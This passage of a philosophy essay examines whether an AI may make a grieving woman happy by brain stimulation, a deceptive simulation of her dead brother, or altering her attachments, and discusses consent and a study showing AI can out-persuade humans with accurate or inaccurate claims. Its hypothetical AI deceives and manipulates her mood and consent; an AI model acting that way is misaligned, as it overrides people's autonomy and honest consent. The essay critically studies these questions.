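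Bypassing someone's reason can also leave them more reasonable afterwards. In his prison example, Douglas notes that the calming spray may work by giving violent prisoners more scope to think before they act. Similarly, if Ana were so depressed that good news couldn't cheer her up, stimulation might restore her ability to respond to it. The AI would still be interfering with her mind, because the stimulation isn't sensitive to reasons. But restoring that ability could help to justify the interference, a justification that wouldn't apply if the AI made her permanently cheerful.

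### Control

Bublitz and Merkel think it matters whether an influence acts through the senses or directly on the brain. Douglas and Forsberg report that Bublitz and Merkel find it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a crime while deliberately making a person suffer mentally often isn't. They want the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination. They think that when one person influences another through the senses, the law has to balance this right against the influencer's own protected interests. Someone who intervenes directly in another person's brain usually has no such interest, so Bublitz and Merkel would normally require consent.

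In his comment on Focquaert and Schermer, Bublitz adds that people have more control over what comes in through their senses. They can notice what they see and hear, but they have no conscious control over electricity, magnetic fields or chemical changes in their brains. He suggests that even when people process sights and sounds unconsciously, they use a system that evolved for the purpose. He admits there may be exceptions, and that people don't fully control how they react to a heartbreaking story.

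This is a reasonable generalisation about films and drugs, but it may not hold for a powerful AI. Ana could walk out of a film, but not out of a simulation that she believes is the real world. An AI that could predict her response to every sight could steer her feelings through her eyes as precisely as through an electrode. On the other hand, if Ana had an electrode and set the level herself, she might have more control over her mood than before. Bublitz accepts this, and thinks control is a problem only when somebody else operates the device without the person's consent. The woman who spent whole days stimulating her own thalamus shows that he is too optimistic, because she set the level herself and still had very little control over her life.

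### Effort, speed and reversibility

Focquaert and Schermer think that whether an intervention acts on the brain or through the senses matters only because it tends to go with how much effort the person has to make. They call interventions that require this effort active, and those that bring about the change by themselves passive. Cognitive behavioural therapy for anger is active because the patient has to practise new ways of thinking day after day. If he starts to feel that he is losing a spontaneity he values, he can resist that part of the change or give up the therapy. Deep brain stimulation, which stops a Parkinson's patient's tremor without any such effort, is passive. Neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity by watching it on a screen, is somewhere in between.

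Focquaert and Schermer are concerned about passive means because these leave less room to reflect and withdraw. A change can come too suddenly for the person to make sense of it, or the person may not notice it at all. They describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's who became euphoric after surgeons implanted a stimulator. He bought several houses with several mortgages, and while the stimulation was on, he denied that his personality had changed. When it was off, his movement problems returned, but he admitted that his judgement had been poor. They conclude that passive means can be acceptable if the person gives informed consent and gets counselling before and afterwards, including help in noticing changes that other people can see.

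Bublitz doubts that effort is what matters. He imagines a state that screens a film about refugees fleeing the Islamic State, and the film changes many viewers' opinions on immigration. It works through their senses, but they make hardly any effort. Someone who takes LSD, by contrast, may spend hours examining their altered perceptions, and this seems to affect what the drug does to them.

Speed doesn't separate the two routes either. Bublitz compares watching psychedelic patterns on a screen with taking a drug that produces the same patterns. Light affects the brain almost as soon as it hits the retina, while the drug first has to pass through the gut and blood. Nor is acting on the brain always harder to reverse. Doctors can switch off a stimulator in minutes, whereas nobody can undo years of psychotherapy. But an off switch only helps if someone wants to use it, and the man with the mortgages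 didn't think anything was wrong while his stimulator was on.

In their reply, Focquaert and Schermer explain that being active, in their sense, centrally involves being able to reflect on the changes. The simulated brother does badly by this standard. Ana spends all day talking to him and worrying about him, but she can't reflect on what the AI has done because she doesn't know it has done anything. If the AI told her it was lifting her mood with an electrode, she could at least ask herself whether she wanted that, although her mood might affect her answer.

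### Whether mental integrity is a separate right

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their mental integrity. But as *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* points out, neither the Charter nor similar treaties explain what mental integrity is.

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, doubt that a right to mental integrity is useful. They argue that some experts define the right so broadly that people violate it all the time, which trivialises the serious cases. Talk of rights also encourages too much confidence in consent, and the idea of mental integrity often conflates changing what is in someone's brain with reading it. They also consider the right unnecessary, because older concepts such as autonomy, manipulation, privacy and harm can explain what is wrong with most violations.

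The barista's antidepressant is a good test of whether a separate right against mental interference is needed. She didn't harm the customer or spy on him. She violated his rights over his body and acted behind his back, but she did both with the asthma drug too, so neither explains why the antidepressant seems worse. Autonomy is the best candidate for an explanation, because people plausibly have a stronger claim to decide about their moods than about their airways. But this comes close to saying that people have a special claim over their minds, which is what defenders of mental integrity believe. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas 2024) tests five rival explanations on a series of cases and argues that all of them leave some of the wrongness unexplained.

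The more serious complaint is that such a right would be too broad. Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, argues that the devices people worry about aren't relevantly different from ordinary intrusions on the mind, and that protecting one person's freedom of thought undermines other people's ability to use theirs. If nobody could affect Ana's mood without her permission, her friends could hardly speak to her. This is a good objection to a broad right against other people, but it has less force against a broad rule for an AI. Unless an AI also has a claim to freedom, it would lose none by holding back.

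*The Mystery of Mental Integrity* defines the threat more narrowly, as coming from neurotechnologies that bypass people's reasoning in ways that reliably alienate them from their own mental states. But if alienation means feeling that a mood isn't really yours, the AI could avoid meeting this definition by making Ana's happiness feel completely natural, even though hiding the change better would hardly make it more acceptable.

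Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies to Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel that rights to bodily, territorial and data integrity all protect a boundary that some system needs to stay integrated. A right to mental integrity would do the same for the mind. Crossing the boundary without consent isn't always trespassing, so a stranger who cheers Ana up by smiling at her needn't have done anything wrong. Aas admits that the right is difficult to specify fully.

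On one way of developing this idea, direct happiness threatens Ana's mental integrity more than the simulation does. Her feelings, beliefs and wishes normally respond to one another. If she stays cheerful whatever she learns, her mood no longer responds to her beliefs and wishes. In the simulation, they all still fit together. She wants her brother to be alive, believes he is, and is happy about it. Her beliefs don't match reality, but a right that protects only the mind's internal order wouldn't cover that.

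### Deception in place of intrusion

So the simulated brother avoids most of the objections to direct happiness. If the AI uses a headset, nothing has to enter Ana's brain, and her happiness comes from her own emotional response. That response is also appropriate, because when she hears her brother's voice on the phone, it is reasonable for her to believe he is alive and to be glad. But he is dead, and it is wrong for the AI to deceive her about it.

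In his prison example, Douglas says that a superintendent may cause a prisoner to believe he will be released tomorrow, if he really will be. A false promise of release could make the prisoner just as happy, and through the same rational process. So working through someone's reason isn't enough to make an influence acceptable. Lies depend on people being reasonable, as when Ana forms a false belief by drawing sensible conclusions from what the AI shows her.

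It seems clearer to treat deception as a separate wrong, which an AI can commit without any intrusion, than to count it as insensitivity to reasons. Someone could argue that deceiving Ana does involve such insensitivity, because the AI would make her believe her brother was alive whether or not he was, so the whole process, from the AI's decision to her belief, doesn't depend on the facts. But on this reading every significant lie interferes with someone's mind in Douglas's sense, and the right becomes as broad as Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel feared.

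Ana already knows her brother is dead. To convince her that he is alive, the AI could remove her memories of his death, or it could stage a phone call from the hospital explaining that the staff had mixed up two patients. Removing her memories would also intrude on her brain, so only the phone call gives a clean comparison between deceiving her and acting on her brain. To keep the comparison fair, we can suppose that she hasn't agreed to anything in either case, and that the AI tells her when it is using the electrode.

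The best reason to think the electrode is worse is that the deceived Ana can still respond to the truth. If she found good evidence that her brother was dead, she would grieve for him. With the electrode in place, she would stay cheerful whatever she found out. Telling her the truth may therefore be enough to undo the lie, but it wouldn't change the mood the electrode produces. This difference matters a great deal if the AI might make mistakes or if other people might reach her. It matters less if the AI controls everything she sees, because she will never find the evidence.

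Deception does more damage than the electrode to the way Ana runs her life. She will make plans around a man who doesn't exist. She might save money for him or turn down a job abroad to stay near him. She can't object to a simulation she doesn't know about, but she can protest against the electrode or ask her friends for help, even if she feels little urge to.

Neither wrong is always worse than the other, because each can be minor or serious. If the AI told Ana one comforting lie, that her brother had died without pain, it would wrong her less than if it fixed her mood for the rest of her life. But when the two methods make her equally happy for equally long, as in her case, deceiving her with the simulation seems worse. People are more willing to take a mood pill than to enter an experience machine, which is weak evidence for this view.

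The AI's honesty about the electrode matters a lot here. If it kept the electrode secret, Ana would look for another explanation for why she felt fine so soon after the funeral. She might conclude that she had never loved her brother very much. The AI would then have intruded on her brain and left her with a false belief about herself, which is arguably as bad as a false belief about him.

### If Ana knows that the scene is simulated

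The AI could also be honest and tell Ana that it can play the part of her brother. If she puts on the headset knowing that he is dead, nobody is deceiving her, though she may still be moved, as people are when they cry at films. If she can take the headset off whenever she likes, she also has about as much control as someone watching a film. But an AI that surrounded her with images of her brother and gave her no way to escape them would wrong her even if she knew they were all fake.

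It is less clear whether her happiness would still be sensitive to reasons. When the AI deceived her, she at least seemed to have an excellent reason to be happy. Now she knows that she doesn't have that reason, and the sound of her brother's voice may soothe her much as the green walls calm the prisoners. But an honest simulation can also give her real reasons to feel better. If it truthfully reminds her that her brother used to tease her for blaming herself for everything, it gives her a good reason to feel less guilty, just as old letters from him could.

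Knowing the truth may also make the simulation less effective. Ana was delighted when her brother walked in partly because he was alive, so if she knows that he isn't, she may at best feel comforted. The example assumes that every route makes her equally happy, but a real AI might be able to make her much happier by lying. If its only rule were not to act directly on her brain, it would be free to lie.

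## Whether produced emotions are authentic

Even if the AI hid nothing from Ana, she might object that the happiness it gave her wasn't authentic. She could mean that the feeling doesn't fit its object, as when someone mistakes another student's exam result for their own and celebrates. Or she could mean that the feeling isn't her own, as when someone says the wine made them so affectionate last night.

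An emotion can fail to fit its object, fail to be the person's own, or both. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, imagined a case of both, in which a young man takes Ecstasy at a party and tells a woman there that he loves her and wants to marry her. He means it, but his feeling isn't based on anything about her, and he won't recognise it as his once the drug wears off. A man who has brooded for years over an imaginary slight feels a resentment that nothing justifies, but the resentment is his own. If a pill made a reckless driver afraid of icy roads, his fear would fit the danger, though he might say it was only the pill.

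### When an emotion fits its object

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if its object merits it. Fear fits a charging bear because the bear is dangerous. Envy fits a rival's success if the rival has something good that you lack. Whether an emotion fits also depends on its strength, so annoyance may fit a late bus when fury doesn't.

In a 2000 paper that Yao calls canonical, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion fits its object with whether it is morally right to feel it. The moralistic fallacy, as they call it, is to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. For example, even if it is mean to envy a friend, the friend may still have something worth envying. Their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, applies the distinction to jokes. A racist joke may be funny, so that amusement fits it, even though there are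 moral reasons not to be amused.

People could make a similar mistake about Ana if they judged whether a feeling fits by whether it is loyal or useful. Her friends might argue that cheerfulness doesn't fit because it would be disloyal so soon after the funeral, and the AI might argue that grief doesn't fit because it does her no good. Her brother's death merits grief because she has lost someone she loved, even if grieving makes her life worse.

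### Happiness about nothing and happiness about something false

*The Rationality of Emotions across Time* sets moods aside and discusses emotions that are about something, because only these can fail to fit their objects. Someone might fear a harmless rabbit, or feel happy after failing to get a job because they have persuaded themselves that they never wanted it.

Direct happiness may have no object. If the AI makes Ana feel content and the contentment isn't about anything, it can't be unfitting. Critics could still complain that it displaces a fitting emotion, grief for her dead brother. They could also point out that moods tend to affect how people feel about particular things, as when a good mood makes jokes seem funnier and strangers kinder. If the electrode made Ana delighted by the funeral flowers or amused by the eulogy, those emotions could be unfitting.

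In the simulation, Ana's joy that her brother is alive fits her beliefs but not the facts. Similarly, a hiker who jumps back from a realistic rubber snake is reasonably afraid, though there is no danger. Some of Ana's other feelings do fit the facts. If the simulated brother tells a good joke, her amusement fits because the joke is funny, even if no person thought of it.

### Whether Ana should grieve

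An emotion can be inaccurate without being bad for anyone. Fear of rabbits is bad for a person mainly because it is unpleasant and keeps them away from rabbits. Happiness is pleasant, so it is harder to say what Ana loses if hers is inaccurate. In the simulation, she loses contact with reality, and that contact may be good for her in itself. Grief is a harder case, because with direct happiness she knows what has happened and just doesn't mind.

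Several philosophers argue that people can fully grasp the value of something only by having a fitting emotion about it. If they are right, Ana could know that her brother is dead and that he mattered without fully understanding either fact. Her lack of grief would then be a lack of understanding, which could count as a loss on theories that treat knowledge as a good. But this seems to support only a limited period of grief, since after a few terrible months Ana has presumably grasped that he is gone.

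The President's Council had a different worry, that people who suffer too little after a death give the dead less significance than they deserve. It discussed St Augustine's sorrow at his mother's death, which he thought showed too much concern for worldly things, and asked whether he should have taken a drug to ease it, had one existed. But the Council also saw nothing noble in crippling despair, or in protracted grief for a spouse or child.

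It is hard to say how much grief a death merits. The death of Ana's brother will be as great a loss in ten years as it was after ten days. If grief has to match the loss, she should grieve just as hard then, and almost everyone who recovers from a bereavement has failed to respond fittingly. Perhaps grief stops being fitting after a while, but it isn't obvious why it should if the loss is the same. If it remains fitting, most people seem better off with emotions that don't fit their losses perfectly.

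Morioka (2012), in *Human Dignity and the Manipulation of the Sense of Happiness*, describes a more extreme case, in which a drug without side effects makes people happy for a couple of days, whatever happens to them. A runaway car kills a small child in front of a parent, and the ambulance crew let the parent take the drug. The parent smiles and says, "Today my child was killed, but how happy I am now!"

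Most people would find this disturbing, but the missing grief doesn't fully explain why. If the crew had instead offered a sedative that left the parent awake but numb for two days, the parent wouldn't have grieved either, yet few people would object. We may be imagining that the parent is happy *about* the death, although the happiness isn't about anything. Or bliss may seem incompatible with loving the child in a way that numbness doesn't. If so, even happiness that isn't about anything can be out of place.

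An unfitting emotion, or the lack of a fitting one, therefore seems worst for a person when it lasts and concerns something central to their life. Feeling cheerful for two hours after the funeral would harm Ana very little, but never grieving for her brother would harm her more, especially if she wants to grieve, as many bereaved people do. A hedonist will deny that she is harmed at all unless she ends up feeling worse.

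Pål-Wallin argues in *Affective Engagement* that emotions express our cares and commitments, and that whether an emotion is fitting depends on what the person feeling it cares about. This would explain why the death merits more grief from Ana than from a stranger. But it also suggests that if the AI weakened her attachment to her brother, her calm would be fitting. Anyone who objects to her calm would have to argue instead that it isn't really hers.

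### Prozac and happiness for no good reason

People have argued about this complaint mostly in connection with antidepressants. In its 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council worried that drugs like Prozac might make people "happy for no good reason at all". Morioka lists two further worries from the report. One is that the drugs might dull people's capacity for psychic pain, so that they learned less from misfortune and sympathised less with others. The other is that the drugs might make people less able to flourish. The Council recommended using them sparingly, so that people could still feel joy at joyous events and sadness at sad ones.

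These worries are largely about fit, but the Council also described a woman called Sally whose happiness did fit. She found a husband and a new job that she probably wouldn't have looked for without Prozac. Her happiness came from things the drug enabled her to do, and she had good reason to be happy about them. The Council still thought people like Sally might wonder whether their happiness was fully their own.

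It isn't clear why they should. Sally might lose her job if she stopped taking Prozac, just as a pilot might lose his if he stopped wearing glasses, but nobody thinks the pilot's career is any less his own. The difference must be that Prozac changed Sally's temperament, which seems closer to who she is than her eyesight.

The bioethicist Carl Elliott made a version of both complaints. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Happiness and Sadness* (2002) records a talk in which he borrowed an example from the novelist Walker Percy. Two men in Short Hills, New Jersey, have rewarding jobs and meaningful relationships. One feels good and at home, and the other feels bad and homeless. A psychiatrist measuring depression would say the first man is better off. Percy wasn't so sure, because some situations call for alienation, guilt or shame. Elliott thought that if we look only at people's inner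 wellbeing, we can't tell whether their feelings are the right response to their predicament. But he conceded that nobody has a right to stop an adult who freely decides to become more outgoing or upbeat.

Elliott's second complaint is that Prozac might give you a better personality, but it wouldn't be your own. Under the ideal of authenticity described in *True to Oneself* (Bolt, 2007), each person has a way of living that is uniquely theirs.

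### DeGrazia's reply

DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, suspects that much of this worry comes from an ambiguity in the word "identity". He reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. The technology alters a person's identity.
2. Altering a person's identity is highly problematic.
3. So the technology is highly problematic.

A person's numerical identity is what makes them the same individual over time. Their narrative identity is how they see themselves, including their central values and the story they would tell about their life. Prozac can change someone's narrative identity, but it doesn't replace them with somebody else. So the first premise is true only of narrative identity, while the second is obvious only for numerical identity.

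A critic can avoid the ambiguity by using "identity" to mean narrative identity throughout. DeGrazia then asks what is wrong with changing it if the person autonomously agrees. Some people answer that everyone has a core that nobody should alter. DeGrazia considers several candidates for this core, including personality and psychological style, such as being worried or confident. Psychotherapy often aims to change these traits, and we usually applaud people who overcome excessive shyness or cynicism. But he thinks a change would be a problem if it cut someone off from reality.

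Bolt replies that narrative identity matters more to people than DeGrazia allows. In one case, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder had tried medication and psychotherapy for twenty-two years before surgeons gave him a brain stimulator. He went to the hospital every three weeks for a year while doctors looked for the best setting. Some settings made him tireless and impulsive, and others made him intensely happy. His friends and family felt he wasn't the same person, and he lost some friends.

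The changes to this man were important even though he was still numerically the same person. DeGrazia can agree with that and still think it was up to the man whether to risk them. Important changes aren't always bad, and the man might reasonably have accepted these to be rid of his disorder.

DeGrazia's defence depends on the person choosing the change. He considers a project of changing yourself authentic if it is autonomous and honest. Bolt reports that DeGrazia counts a choice as autonomous only if the person identifies with the preference behind it, and only if that identification doesn't come mainly from influences they would find alienating on careful reflection. His defence therefore helps Ana if she decides she would like to be more cheerful, but it doesn't support an AI that decides for her.

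### Patients who say that treatment made them themselves

Some patients say that a drug made them more authentic. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* retells the story of one of them, Tess, whom the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described in *Listening to Prozac*. Tess had suffered abuse as a child and was depressed. On Prozac, her work became more satisfying and her relationships improved. She stopped taking it after nine months, and about eight months later she told Kramer, "I'm not myself."

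It is hard to believe that Tess is wrong about this, because depression can prevent a person from doing what they care about, and a drug can remove that obstacle. Yet she would have to be wrong if only feelings with a natural origin could be her own. Elliott was more cautious because he noticed that people described many other changes in the same way. Bodybuilders told him that steroids made them look on the outside the way they felt on the inside, and a drug company used a line like Tess's in its advertisements. He concluded that people now find it natural to describe almost any welcome change as becoming who they really are.

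Other patients report the opposite. *I want to live life, not just be in it!* describes people who chose to reduce or stop their psychiatric medication. Oliver called his medication a "pressure cap" on who he really was. Hannah knew that she loved her children and her partner but had no feelings for them. These people wanted to come off their drugs, so their accounts don't show how common such experiences are, but they do make it implausible that treatment always brings out the true self.

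Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who receive brain stimulation have similar concerns. *Becoming more oneself* reports that they particularly wanted to know whether they had become more or less themselves. It warns against answering this just by asking whether they like the change, because becoming more like your ideal self isn't the same as becoming more yourself.

*Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* describes two views of the true self that lead to different answers. On an essentialist view, the true self consists of stable core traits, so people should alter themselves as little as possible. On an existentialist view, being true to yourself means living by values you have endorsed on reflection, which might include wanting to be more cheerful. The existentialist view fits Tess's case better, since she didn't have to stay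 depressed to be authentic.

If Ana said she felt like herself, her testimony would be weaker evidence than Tess's. Kramer prescribed Prozac for depression and couldn't control whether Tess would feel like herself on it, but an AI that could produce any feeling could also produce that one. If Ana told her friends that she had never felt more like herself, they would learn only that the AI had produced this feeling too. They would have better evidence that her new mood was authentic if the AI had left that feeling alone and the mood suited the things she cared about before.

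### Informed and autonomous happiness

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that a life goes well for a person to the extent that they are authentically happy with it. He used "happiness" to mean life satisfaction, which for him included both feeling fulfilled and judging that things are going well by one's own standards. This satisfaction is authentic if it is both informed and autonomous.

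Happiness is informed if it doesn't depend on the person being ignorant or mistaken about their life. Sumner didn't require all of the person's beliefs to be true. A false belief is a problem only if learning the truth would change how they feel about their life. For example, someone may discover that a partner was unfaithful during years they thought were happy. Sumner left it to that person to decide how much the discovery counts against those years.

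Satisfaction is autonomous if the person judges their life by standards that are their own. Sumner was thinking of people who say they are content because they have learned from poverty or oppression to expect very little. Their contentment isn't a reliable guide to how well their lives are going, even if they aren't mistaken about any facts.

The simulated brother fails the first test because Ana would be devastated to learn the truth. Weakening her attachment to her brother fails the second test if the AI does it without her agreement, because the AI would then be choosing the standards by which she judges her life. This explains why her calm seemed wrong even though it fits what she now cares about.

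Direct happiness is harder to assess. Ana knows that her brother is dead and that the AI is lifting her mood, so she isn't misinformed. But if she still judges that her life is going badly, she isn't happy in Sumner's sense, however good she feels. If the mood makes her judge that her life is going well, it matters whether she is still applying her own standards or feels too cheerful to apply any. Sumner designed his tests for satisfaction with a life, and they are less informative about a pleasant mood that comes with no judgement.

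### Moods that nobody chose

Defenders of direct happiness can point out that ordinary moods often have no reasons behind them either. Ana might wake up cheerful because she slept well, and her usual temperament depends partly on genes she didn't choose. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, argues that natural selection set our usual level of happiness regardless of our wellbeing. He sees no reason to treat engineered happiness as less real.

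This is a good reply to the view that a mood belongs to a person only if they have reasons for it. We accept that a friend's good mood is her own even when it comes from a good night's sleep. The reply also counts against the idea that natural moods are always our own, since depression can feel foreign to the person who has it.

The reply doesn't show that the AI may produce the mood. A falling branch can break someone's leg without wronging them, but that doesn't make it all right for a neighbour to break it. The AI also chooses a mood for Ana, which sleep doesn't do. The complaint that someone else is managing her feelings isn't a complaint about where moods come from.

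Ordinary moods also change in response to events. If Ana woke up cheerful after a good night's sleep and then heard that a friend had died, she wouldn't stay cheerful, whereas an electrode could keep her cheerful despite the news. So the reply shows at most that a mood can be hers without a reason when her other thoughts and feelings can still change it. The more the AI protects Ana's mood from bad news, the less that mood resembles the ones that sleep and genes normally give people.

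### Happiness that takes over

Morioka objects to this sort of undisturbable happiness on grounds of dignity. The parent who takes his drug may still be able to judge that most people would find the child's death tragic, but has no choice except to feel happy, and so loses what Morioka calls the "freedom to feel unhappiness". He connects this to Immanuel Kant's view that people have a duty not to make themselves playthings of their inclinations.

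Morioka imagines someone forcing the drug on a man and then torturing him, to show that something has gone wrong even though the man feels wonderful. Surely nobody would say this was fine because he was happy throughout, but torture is wrong for many reasons, so we learn little about the drug from this case. The bereaved parent is a better example because nobody is mistreating the parent in any other way.

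Morioka then replaces the drug with a brain implant that has an on/off switch. A person who turns it on becomes so happy that they never want to turn it off. He thinks they have a formal freedom to stop but no substantive freedom, much like an addict who never thinks of quitting. On his view, a person who lives with dignity is not dominated by happiness, unhappiness, or their own desires.

Despair can dominate a person too, so Morioka accepts drugs that lift people out of it, even if people come to depend on the drugs. He is also inclined to let adults choose drug-induced bliss if it harms nobody else, because he thinks we have a right to do foolish things. On his view, the AI could relieve grief that had taken over Ana's life, but filling her with happiness would only replace one kind of domination with another.

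Morioka admits he hasn't yet explained why "dignity" is the only word that describes what people lose in his examples. His argument also depends on how strong and rigid the happiness is. A mild lift in mood that still let Ana cry at her brother's grave wouldn't dominate her.

### Raising the baseline

Pearce proposes something closer to this mild lift. He wants to raise the level around which people's moods fluctuate while still letting them rise and fall with events. In the original 1999 essay, *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he called the result "gradients" of lifelong wellbeing. He hoped to achieve it by changing people's genes and thought of drugs and electrodes as stopgaps. In the 2026 revision, he also warns against increasing people's pleasure while removing their motivation.

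Suppose that 0 is a neutral mood, negative numbers are unpleasant, and Ana's feelings shift by the same amounts after the AI raises her baseline:

| Baseline | Usual mood | A good day | News of her brother's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 4 | −8 |
| Raised by 3 | 4 | 7 | −5 |
| Raised by 10 | 11 | 14 | 2 |

With either increase, her mood still falls by 9 points when she hears the news, so her feelings could help her tell good events from bad ones. With the smaller increase, she is happier than before on most days and the death still hurts. Some people are cheerful by nature, and nobody thinks they can't really grieve.

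With the larger increase, Ana feels good even when she hears that her brother has died. She feels less good than usual, but it is doubtful that this counts as grief, because grief involves feeling that something terrible has happened. Pearce's original essay imagines a future in which suffering is physiologically inconceivable, so his full proposal looks more like the last row than the middle one. His gradients answer the complaint that feelings no longer respond to events, but they answer the complaint about fit only if the baseline stays low enough for a terrible loss to feel terrible.

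The complaint about ownership remains. Pearce can reply that Ana didn't choose her old baseline either. This reply seems sufficient for a child born with a higher baseline, who never had another temperament and would grow up with this one as people do now. But Ana has lived with her old baseline for years. It has affected whom she became close to and how she remembers her brother, and it is part of what her friends know about her. She might be glad to change it, as Tess was, but nothing in Pearce's proposal makes the new baseline her own if the AI raises it without asking.

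## What consent can and cannot permit

If Ana asked the AI to raise her baseline, nobody could complain that it had done so without asking. By consenting, a person permits acts that would otherwise violate her rights, including any right she has against interference with her mind. But according to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, consent is valid only if the person is capable of deciding, agrees voluntarily, and understands what she is authorising.

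Philosophers have worked out these conditions mostly for medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* adds that people consent to an act under a particular description. If Ana says "make me feel better" and has a new job in mind, she hasn't consented to an electrode. Patients and research volunteers can normally withdraw consent, even after agreeing several times. So Ana's consent would have to be informed, voluntary, competent and revocable.

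These conditions are more demanding for some acts than for others. When a patient silently holds out an arm for a blood draw, the nurse doesn't have to explain every remote risk. The encyclopedia suggests that consent has to be more robust when an intervention is riskier, has a bigger effect or raises more controversial questions of value, and when nobody supervises the person carrying it out. Telling Ana about a job vacancy needs hardly any consent. The other three routes could change her whole life, and people might be unable to supervise an AI far more capable than they are.

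The routes differ mainly in what Ana would have to understand and whether she could withdraw:

| Route | What she would have to understand | Whether she could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on her brain | That she will feel fine whatever happens, and for how long | Yes, if the AI stops when she asks, but she may never want to ask |
| A simulated world | That she will believe her brother is alive and forget that she agreed | No, as long as she takes the simulation for reality |
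| Changing what she cares about | Which attachments will weaken and what will replace them | She can ask for the old attachment back, but has lost her main reason to |
| Changing her circumstances | What the AI is arranging for her | Yes, she can quit the job or stop seeing the people |

How easily Ana could withdraw from direct happiness depends largely on how the AI produces it. If it made her crave the feeling, her right to withdraw would be worth little. But Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, points out that a person could enjoy stimulation and be indifferent to whether it continued. In that case Ana could stop much more easily, though feeling wonderful might still affect her decision.

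### Threats, desperation and temptation

Coercion is the clearest threat to voluntariness. Philosophers usually define it as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than they are or should be unless they agree. Even if the AI never threatened Ana, she might be afraid to refuse it. When a doctor asks her own patient to join a study she is running, he may worry that his care will suffer if he refuses. Medical ethicists often doubt his consent even if the worry is unfounded. If the AI ran Ana's hospital and her bank, she could have the same worry about refusing its offer.

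Desperation, by contrast, does not in itself invalidate consent. If Ana can't bear her grief and nothing else has helped, she can still validly consent to an electrode, just as someone can consent to an unpleasant drug because they would die without it. But it would matter if the AI itself had limited her alternatives. The encyclopedia describes researchers who give poor patients a life-saving drug whether or not they join a trial, which lets the patients decide about the trial more freely. Similarly, Ana's consent would be more voluntary if the AI was already helping her find company and work, and would keep helping if she refused the electrode.

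Bioethicists also worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that people can't think properly about its risks. Lifelong happiness sounds like such an offer, but philosophers who have studied undue inducement think it is rarer than these bioethicists assume, and most people say they would turn down the experience machine.

### An AI that argues too well

The AI might get Ana's agreement without threats or bribes, just by being very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current systems are, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 online survey participants. Each participant talked to an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, or, as a control, to an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human. In the first three experiments,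 the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

In the first two experiments, the AI moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation did. Elite debaters did about 6 points worse than the AI, although they had prepared and could win £1,000 bonuses. Coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap to about 4 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p.

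The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages averaged about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

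Persuasion doesn't in itself make consent less voluntary. If the AI gives Ana good reasons to accept an electrode and she changes her mind because of them, her consent is better informed. But the experiment suggests that an AI could also win her agreement with a flood of bad reasons. Even if it told her only true things, it would have to choose which ones and in what order. The encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, and leaves open how far this undermines consent.

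Suppose the AI knew that Ana would say yes after one honest explanation and no after another. If it picked the one that got a yes, it would in effect be choosing her answer, and it is hard to see how that answer could give it permission. A good friend may also know exactly what would persuade her. The friend's influence is acceptable if they tell her what seems true and important, and would have told her the same things if they had expected her to refuse. An AI could meet this standard too, but Ana would have trouble checking that it did.

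The experiment has limits as evidence about Ana. Most people care much less about their opinion on UK policy than about how they will feel for the rest of their lives, and they might resist persuasion more when the stakes are higher. The AI's effect had also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time the researchers contacted people from the policy experiments again, five to ten months later. But this wouldn't protect Ana if a single yes let the AI make a permanent change, because her opinion could drift back after the change was made. Her agreement would be better evidence of what she wants if she gave it again after several months in which the AI hadn't raised the subject.

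### Agreeing to a world she can't leave

People can consent to deception. The audience at a magic show does, and the encyclopedia discusses a patient who asks the doctor to lie if the prognosis is hopeless. So if Ana asked for the simulated brother, the AI might not wrong her by deceiving her. But if the simulation works only because she has forgotten agreeing to it, she can't withdraw her consent once she is inside, because she doesn't know she is in a simulation.

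Ana might try to give up, in advance, her right to withdraw. People can autonomously sign medical directives that bind their future selves, so stopping her may seem disrespectful. But most of us think nobody can sign away certain rights, such as the right not to be a slave. The encyclopedia suggests that these may include the right to leave a medical trial and the right to revoke consent to an intrusion into one's body. If they also include the right to leave a simulation, Ana can't validly consent to staying in one for good.

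A patient under general anaesthetic can't withdraw consent either, yet we think the surgeon still has it. But the anaesthetic wears off after a few hours, and the patient makes no decisions in the meantime. Ana could spend decades in the simulation making decisions she would never have made if she had known the truth. An evening with her simulated brother would be more like the anaesthetic, even if she forgot during it that he was dead.

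A longer simulation could let Ana withdraw in a few ways. The AI could bring her out every two years, as Nozick's machine does, restore her memories and ask whether she wanted to go back. She would then have a real choice, but she would lose her brother again each time. She could instead authorise a friend to end the simulation, though the friend would see only that she looked happy. Or the AI could agree to tell her everything if she ever seriously wondered whether her world was real and said she would want to know. This would give her some control without spoiling the illusion, as long as the AI didn't manipulate what she saw to keep her from wondering.

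### Whether anyone can be informed about permanent bliss

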